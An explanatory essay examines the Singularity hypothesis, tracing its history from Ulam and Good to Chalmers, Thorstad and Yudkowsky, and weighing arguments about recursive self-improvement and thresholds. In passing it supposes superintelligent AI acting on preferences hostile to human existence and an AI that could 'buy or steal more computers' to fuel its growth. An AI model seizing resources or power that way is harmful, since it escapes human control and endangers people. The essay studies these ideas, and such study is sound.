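# The Singularity hypothesis: its three claims and the arguments for and against each

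## What does the Singularity hypothesis claim?

The Singularity hypothesis combines three claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). First, AI will cross a threshold of ability after which it drives most of its own progress, and that progress will speed up. Second, AI will then become vastly superior to humans in every domain. Third, the outcome will be either a utopia or a catastrophe.

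Mathematicians and physicists use "singularity" for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, such as the centre of a black hole, where density is infinite in theory. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a break in human history, but they have never fully agreed on which break they mean.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets the threshold at a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

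Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation is better at making the next. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that would result. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through a whole research system of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. Using more AI in the laboratory is not enough to establish recursive self-improvement, since a better tool for one part of the work may leave the system's general research ability unchanged.

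The capability threshold is the level of ability past which AI drives most AI progress and that progress speeds up. It may differ from AGI. An AI that was excellent at machine-learning research but poor at much else could cross it without being general, while a general AI might not cross it if running many copies cost too much.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest source is a second-hand account in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam wrote only one sentence about it, without giving a date or mentioning thinking machines. Later writers presented the remark as better documented than it was. In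 *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil puts Ulam's paraphrase in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words.

The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers, like many who quote the passage, leaves out this condition, which is a mistake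 because the promise depends on people controlling the machine.

Good did not regard the outcome as settled. His essay opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he estimated the machine's value by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. He thought a million times that amount might not be extravagant, but he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

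Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but replied that if someone could build one, double the money would fairly probably buy ultraintelligence. He gave no derivation for this guess, but the hypothesis relies on a similar assumption, that human level is not a natural stopping point for machines.

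Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the name in a 1983 opinion piece. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reproduces a passage from it that describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge made the case at length in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human minds would be much easier than building artificial ones from scratch. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress. He also thought Good had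 stopped short of the disturbing conclusion that a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil popularized the word and changed its meaning. He uses it for a future period when technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their machines. In his account, growth rates stay finite but look infinite to anyone who has not been enhanced. He called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian".

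People have since used the word even more loosely. In 2025 Elon Musk placed humanity on the "event horizon" of the singularity, and a few months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we were already past it. According to a footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), only hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, yet people now use the word for any rapid take-off. Chalmers had already sorted the usages by strength. In the loosest sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence become infinite. For example, if machines design their own successors, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules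 this out, and he settled on a middle sense, in which the singularity is Good's explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who counts himself a believer in an intelligence explosion, was annoyed to see different ideas about the Singularity mixed into what he called "Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

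The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, claims that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version of this claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so careful forecasters can predict when AI will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will become different in kind once technology creates smarter minds. Supporters of the strong version argue that no one can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level.

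The intelligence explosion school goes back to Good. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction in that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

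Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, consider a forecast that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress departs from the old growth curve as soon as faster minds do the work.

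The Singularity hypothesis, as stated in the three claims at the start, is an intelligence explosion view. It requires a self-feeding loop but not smooth historical curves. It also conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, because saying that the outcome will be a utopia or a catastrophe is already a prediction about it. The writers do not all fit neatly into one view. Vinge, for example, also described progress creating ever more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, which is the same runaway process that Good described.

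### From one claim to the next

The hypothesis depends on two inferences. The first is from the threshold to superiority. If AI improves AI, and each round speeds up the next, then ability should grow until it is far above the human level in every domain. This also requires the growth to last and to be broad. It will not last if it soon meets a limit or a step that nobody can speed up. Better AI research produces better AI researchers, but it may not produce better surgeons and negotiators at a similar rate.

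Good's argument avoids this difficulty because it reverses the order. It starts with a machine that by definition surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and the explosion comes afterwards. But the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, so an advocate can start the loop from an AI that is merely excellent at AI research. That starting point is easier to believe, but the advocate then has to argue separately for all-round superiority.

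The other inference, from superiority to an extreme outcome, is often made in a single clause. According to the account of extinction risk in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power" to act on them. The inference requires both that superior intelligence brings power over the world and that the use of that power ends either very well or very badly. John Danaher, whose blog essay *The Singularity* (2012) divides the debate into separate theses, considered the relation between intelligence and power one of its more important questions. If power is the capacity to act in the real world, a machine might be extremely intelligent and have none.

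Because the links between the claims are inferences, people can accept one claim and reject the next. Someone may expect AI to take over its own development but doubt that it will excel at everything, or think that the acceleration will level off a little above human level. Someone else may accept superintelligence but expect a strange, mixed future. Kurzweil's own description of the period puts him in this last group, so the most famous advocate of the Singularity disagrees with the third claim as worded, even though the details of his picture are rosy.

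Each claim supports the next, but one can also accept a later claim without the earlier one. Danaher describes a position on which AI will surpass humans without a recursive explosion, and he notes that many of the practical consequences would be much the same. Steady, human-led progress could in principle produce such AI. He adds that an AI good only at killing people would be bad enough, in which case a catastrophe could happen even if the first two claims were false.

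The Singularity hypothesis is true only if all three of its claims are, so someone can think each claim at least as likely as not, given the claims before it, and still think the hypothesis is probably false. For example, suppose a person gives a 70 percent chance that AI crosses the threshold, a 60 percent chance of superiority if it does, and a 50 percent chance of an extreme outcome if both happen. That person should give the hypothesis a 21 percent chance.

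### Other ways of dividing it

Other writers have also split the idea in three, along different lines. Danaher divided it into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. The explosion thesis is that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI above human level will very probably have goals opposed to ours or act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that nobody can avoid creating such an AI, though a weaker version allows that people could still contain it. Danaher treated each thesis as a point on a scale, so that a person's view is a position in a three-dimensional space. He called the combination of all three strong forms the "AI-pocalypse". His own position was unsettled. He put the chance of AI above human level at about 0.75 but could not estimate the chance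 of an explosion.

Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, looked for what careful accounts of the Singularity have in common. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, identified three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The growing quantity varies from author to author (intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output), and the discontinuity is a turning point in history past which we cannot foresee events. These elements help show where critics disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the arrival of superintelligence above earlier leaps in complexity. Eden also warned that the word "Singularity" covers two scenarios, an often dystopian one about artificial minds and a usually utopian one about enhanced humans, and that mixing them had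 caused endless confusion. The Singularity hypothesis concerns only artificial minds, and it allows for either a dystopian or a utopian outcome.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) adopts an earlier formula by Eden and colleagues, in which accelerating growth in some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. Its growth is exponential or faster and continues over many orders of magnitude; Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two advocates whom Thorstad cites, set the minimum at two to three orders above the human level. The discontinuity is a point beyond which human fate depends largely on how we interact with such agents.

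| Claim in the Singularity hypothesis | Danaher | Eden | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then self-feeding progress | Explosion | Acceleration | Accelerating growth |
| Vast superiority in every domain | Where the explosion leads | Superintelligence | General intelligence, orders of magnitude above human |
| Utopia or catastrophe | Unfriendliness and inevitability (the catastrophe only) | Discontinuity | Discontinuity |

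The rows match only roughly. A discontinuity is weaker than a utopia or a catastrophe, since history could break sharply with its past without leading to either. The middle row matters more. Treating "general intelligence" as one growing quantity assumes a lot, because a single number can't describe a machine that is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Thorstad knows that critics attack the concept, but he grants it for the sake of argument, and he also grants that AI could approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that AI would then grow far more intelligent than us.

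## How does the argument get from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Thorstad's concession leaves only the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in dispute, because a machine could match people and never go far beyond them. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful case for that step in *The Singularity*. He numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

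Chalmers used "AI" on its own for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argued from three premises:

1. The equivalence premise: human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: if human-level AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
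3. The amplification premise: if AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ (superintelligence) will exist before too long, absent defeaters. The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute its premises or the qualifiers "before too long" and "absent defeaters".

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, and in 2012 he answered them in a second article, also titled *The Singularity*. By his count, about four commentators thought a singularity likely, eleven leaned that way, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright.

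### "Soon after" and "absent defeaters"

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the steps past human level, but he chose the wording that was easier to defend. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture makes societies cleverer, intelligence would eventually reach AI++ without any explosion. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 IQ points, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but would not come close to AI++, which requires a gap like the one between a mouse and a human.

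A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a lack of energy. Others are motives: people might lose interest in building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might work out that creating a successor is against its own interests. Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle. In a discussion at the West Point military academy, however, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists restrictions that companies or governments could adopt, including limits on how much capabilities may rise each month and mandatory pauses at certain levels. These would be defeaters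 if they stopped AI developers from building a system they were able to build.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and attacked it on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that the clause about defeaters reduces the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for any premise, and extrapolated from the growth of computing power. In the published article, Chalmers defines the three terms, gives reasons for each premise, and rejects hardware trends as a guide to when AI will arrive. Even with the clause about defeaters, the premises could be false. If an AI+ lacked the ability to design anything better than itself, the amplification premise would be false, because no defeater would have been involved.

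Chalmers admitted in a footnote that his "absent defeaters" clause is somewhat vague. A shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or it might mean that the capacity was never there. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true in a world where AI research stalls for lack of chips and superintelligence never arrives. The Singularity hypothesis says that AI will become vastly superior, with no such condition, so an advocate who relies on Chalmers has to argue separately that nothing will prevent this.

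Jesse Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argued that something will predictably stop us from reaching superintelligence. He said the argument proves "both too much and too little". If superintelligence is likely, he reasoned, it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings would run simulated worlds containing far more minds than the original one. We are then probably simulated ourselves, and our creators are likely to destroy us before we become superintelligent and threaten them. Chalmers had some sympathy with the idea that we might be in a simulation. But he expected that most simulations would run unobserved, as scientists leave computer jobs running overnight, and that their makers could prevent anything dangerous from leaking out, so they would have little reason to fear us. Prinz also suggested that humanity might destroy itself by more ordinary means,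 such as disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers accepted this, because his conclusion holds only if no such defeater occurs.

### Human-level AI and one step past it

Chalmers supported the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a successful emulation would be a human-level AI.

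John Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus objected, on different grounds, that human thought goes beyond what a computer can do. Chalmers replied that the argument does not require an ordinary computer. If brains rely on some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that relies on it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. That would not affect the argument, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour, and a machine whose outputs look superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

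Several commentators in the symposium thought emulation would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen the body and its surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and a society to live in, or simulate both. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as the brain. Chalmers replied by pointing to his generous time limit, which allowed a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

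Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence blindly, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only a handful of planets in the universe, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live on one of them. The fact that it evolved here is therefore little evidence of how hard it was. Because of this objection, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

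The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent machine. If people reach human level by an extendible method, AI+ follows almost by definition. But not every method is extendible. Chalmers gave the example of ordinary reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but can't easily be improved to create more intelligent people. Brain emulation, the method that best supports the equivalence premise, may not be extendible either, because once the copy is accurate enough, more accuracy does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought emulated brains could still help, for example by running on fast hardware and searching for a better method. He also judged machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming to be probably extendible. AI companies now rely on machine learning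 and do not emulate brains, so the doubt about emulation matters less than it did in 2010.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. That is probably true, but the extension premise requires only one modest improvement, from human level to a little above the best human. To reject it, a critic would have to argue that human intelligence is at or near an upper limit. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached such a limit so recently.

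### From better to far better

The amplification premise is much more ambitious. Chalmers derived it from Good's reasoning by mathematical induction, which proves that something holds for every number in a series by showing that it holds for the first and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ (delta) the gap in intelligence between them. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it should also be a better designer, able to design a machine, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design AI₃, and so on. If every step holds, the series eventually reaches AI++.

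Each step from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose that each generation after AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, so that the growth compounds. Now suppose instead that returns diminish in the way Chalmers described, so that a 10 percent gain is followed by a 5 percent gain, then a 2.5 percent gain, and so on. Every machine still builds a better machine, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are. A third case lies in between, with gains of 10 percent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10 percent, and so on.

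| Generations after AI₁ | Constant gain of 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Generations needed to reach 100 | 49 | never | about 60 billion billion |

In the last column, intelligence has no upper limit, yet for practical purposes the explosion never happens. So even if each machine builds a better one, it doesn't follow that some machine will be far better. For that, the gains must also not shrink too much from one machine to the next.

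*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes the same point with an example in which each generation improves by only half as much as the last, so a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence. McDermott had already raised this objection in the symposium, where he called Chalmers's argument unsound because a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series, which requires each AI to exceed its creator by at least δ, so the gains cannot shrink towards zero. The reply is correct, but a critic can accept the definition and still doubt that such a series of machines will ever exist.

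Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times the starting level, and each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, that takes 49 generations. This is a weaker requirement than unlimited growth, though 49 is still a lot of generations.

The induction doesn't specify how long each generation would take. To support "soon after," Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, or about four years at one a month. Ord calls generation time a neglected parameter that plays a pivotal role in any intelligence explosion.

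The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If four machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each is ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proportional gains shrink from 100 percent to 50 and then 33. Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other. He therefore allowed only scales that fit our intuitive sense of what it is to be far more intelligent. This is reasonable, but it makes the proportionality thesis partly a claim about our intuitions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that any scale people devise would be too centred on humans to measure machines properly. Chalmers answered that such a scale would at least measure something people care about.

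Two more commentators rejected the amplification premise. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a system that can do only what an ordinary computer can do will never create one that can do more. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class of computation. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the same class, which may leave plenty of room for greater intelligence. The engineer Igor Aleksander held that building an AI with more than human intelligence would require a complete understanding of our own minds. Chalmers thought that artificial evolution and machine learning could produce one without it. Awret (2012) reports in the *Introduction* to the symposium that Aleksander also argued that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity. This objection is more serious because it directly challenges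 the proportionality thesis.

### What supports the proportionality thesis?

Chalmers gave very little positive evidence for this step. He suggested that a 10 percent increase in intellectual capacities would probably produce all sorts of breakthroughs, leading to a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. As evidence, he wrote that Alan Turing's design capacity was relatively close to an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

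Thorstad first objects that this example shows at most that returns were high at one moment in the history of computing, whereas an intelligence explosion needs them to stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing also worked at the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available and nobody had yet run short of resources, so sceptics can accept that returns were high then.

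Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so extra intelligence does not reliably bring extra design capacity. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design skill alone, but Thorstad thinks this fails too. It is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design skill, or that the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's achievements are a reason to think the gap was huge.

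Walsh similarly argued that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017) quotes and answers this objection in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Walsh applied the objection to the wrong passage, though. The sentence he took from Chalmers, about improving a learning algorithm, describes what human researchers would do after building a human-level AI. It belongs to the extension premise, which does not yet require machines to improve anything. The objection is much more damaging to the amplification premise, which requires machines to make the improvements themselves.

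The objections show that Chalmers had given little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, though not that it is false. He came close to saying so himself. In 2012 he wrote that his arguments, and the prospects for a full singularity, might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He also repeated a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains limit how far anyone can go. An advocate of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different.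 The most natural answer is that a designer can change the machine's "brain" and a teacher can't change the pupil's. That removes the limit set by human brains, but it doesn't show that better designers would produce proportionally better designers.

Chalmers also had a fallback argument that even if returns in intelligence diminish, machines could still become enormously faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which implies a speed-up of more than 150 million times. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise separates an explosion of intelligence itself from a speed explosion, which is a rapid or infinite increase in computing resources. The fallback is plausible, but it replaces the proportionality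 thesis with an assumption about hardware, which needs its own defence.

Recent writers have mostly stopped treating Good's conclusion as automatic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents models in which diminishing returns or bottlenecks may prevent the explosion. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They may be right about safety, but defending a claim weaker than vast superiority does not support the amplification premise. For the strong version they rely on evidence about progress in machine learning, which is appropriate because the proportionality thesis is an empirical claim.

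### The argument without general intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single measurable thing, which many researchers deny. Chalmers therefore gave a second version that relies only on particular capacities. Its two premises are that some capacity G is self-amplifying and that G is linked to another capacity H that we care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

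He made both premises exact. Let G measure the first capacity, and let G′ be the highest G that a system can give to a machine it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if, among the systems that descend from that one, an increase in G always brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Suppose people can build a machine with 1.1 times their own G. Its G′ is then at least 1.1 times theirs, so it can build a machine with at least 1.21 times the human level of G, and the series continues as before. This is the proportionality thesis applied to a narrower ability. The narrower version is easier to believe, because a better programmer is more obviously useful for building better programmers than a more intelligent person is for building more intelligent people.

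The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers required only that G loosely tracks H, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees at least that much H. If G grows 10 percent per generation, and a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, then H takes 73 generations to grow a hundredfold, while G takes 49.

But loose tracking is a weak condition that can hold without being much use. Suppose a skill gains one point each time G grows tenfold. Enough G will produce any score, so G loosely tracks the skill. If G grows 10 percent per generation, however, raising the score from 1 to 100 takes about 2,400 generations, and G would have to keep amplifying itself throughout. Some skills also have a ceiling. No amount of programming ability will produce a player that does better than perfect play at noughts and crosses, so G cannot even loosely track that skill.

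Pigliucci complained that Chalmers's talk did not specify G, the capacities linked to it, or the mapping between them. In the article, Chalmers does specify the mapping and suggests candidates for G and H, but he does not show that any real pair of capacities meets the conditions.

The claim that AI would surpass humans in every domain depends on the tracking premise, because an advocate needs G to track each ability, from science and persuasion to warfare and surgery. Chalmers wrote that most of the capacities we care about do not amplify themselves, and that it is a substantive question whether each one correlates with a capacity that does. He found the correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He also warned that capacities that are correlated in humans may not be in machines.

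He had two replies to the worry. First, the correlation only has to hold within some type of system that people could build, not across all possible systems. Second, G doesn't have to track H itself, only the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, a machine that is very good at design but bad at surgery could design another machine that is a very good surgeon. The second reply is stronger, because it lets a narrow explosion spread to other domains through specialist machines. But it assumes that design skill is what limits progress in surgery, and that the designer doesn't also need, say, years of data from operating theatres.

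Chalmers ended up claiming less than the hypothesis does. He suspected that enough capacities would be correlated to make an explosion interesting, and concluded that there is a prima facie case that "a number of interesting cognitive capacities will explode", but not that all of them will.

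## Is there a threshold after which progress feeds itself?

Chalmers left open when machines would start to improve their successors and how long each round would take. Other writers have tried to answer both questions with simple equations. They define the threshold in different ways, however, and AI could cross one threshold years before another.

### What people mean by the threshold

The lowest threshold is parity with an average human, which Chalmers called "AI". Reaching it would matter a lot to the economy but perhaps not much to AI research, because the average human can't do AI research.

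Parity with the best AI researchers is more relevant, but a single machine at that level adds only one good researcher to a field of thousands. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, listed three milestones: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for, a capacity near that of the whole computer science community, and a capacity many times greater. He thought that getting from the first to the second would take about ten years, the time needed to build ten thousand copies while hardware got cheaper. He placed a machine that could usefully work on improving itself before all three, so in his scheme self-improvement begins while AI is still below the human level.

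Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do every part of the work. A system that designs experiments as well as the best scientists would not meet this standard if people still had to do another step. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes full automation and examines whether progress would then speed up through better software alone, with no additional computer hardware. If so, a shortage of chips would not prevent very sudden gains in ability.

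In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different threshold, the crossover, past which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of everyone else. Most useful tools are nowhere near it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. Google's staff also search the web, but if they spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would reach the crossover only if making its products 10 percent better made its staff close to 10 percent more productive.

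Full automation of software research does not guarantee the crossover. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing power effectively available to AI has grown about tenfold a year, because each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 percent of that growth. An AI that took over all the work on algorithms but kept the old pace would therefore contribute less than half of it, with the rest coming from investors and chip makers. AI could also reach the crossover before full automation, while people still did a small but necessary part of the work.

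The crossover is weaker than the capability threshold in the Singularity hypothesis, because it doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor to explain when a process can sustain its own growth. Enrico Fermi and his team ran it at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. If k is below 1, any burst of neutrons dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time, until k passed 1 and the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

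The speed of a chain reaction depends on how soon the neutrons come out as well as on k. Fermi's k was 1.0006, but about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of the fragments that fission leaves behind. Without these late neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only at their slow pace. If the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

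Yudkowsky said that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used k to sort opinions about AI into three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** For most problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. Suppose 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3, the logarithm of 1,000 to base 10. If the AI puts that gain back into the work, 1,003 units bring a gain of 3.0013, and the next round adds practically nothing.
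- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI would gradually raise its growth rate. Hanson, for example, predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
- **Explosion (prompt k far above 1).** An AI can put its gains straight back into its own software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. People have never been able to rebuild their own brains in this way.

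Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking ability did not require exponentially more evolution. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Fermi had calculated in advance that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but Yudkowsky thought no one understood intelligence well enough to make a forecast like that. He hoped only to learn whether k was below 1, near it or far above it.

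### The speed explosion

A simple version of the explosion requires faster computers but no cleverer software. In a 1996 passage that Hutter repeats in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time the next one takes. The doublings then take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... years, which add up to 4 years. Chalmers used the same series for his strictest sense of "singularity". After ten doublings the AIs run about a thousand times faster, and about a day and a half remains before their speed becomes infinite.

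Solomonoff had published a more detailed version in 1985. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, and that this rate of progress is proportional to the size of the research community, which grows as people spend money on artificial scientists:

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the community (1 at the start), x is the computing power that a dollar buys (also 1 at the start), R is yearly spending, and A is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 per year. The two equations combine into one:

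dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. R = 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to match the whole human community, and at that level c reaches infinity in less than five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore lengthens the wait less than fivefold.

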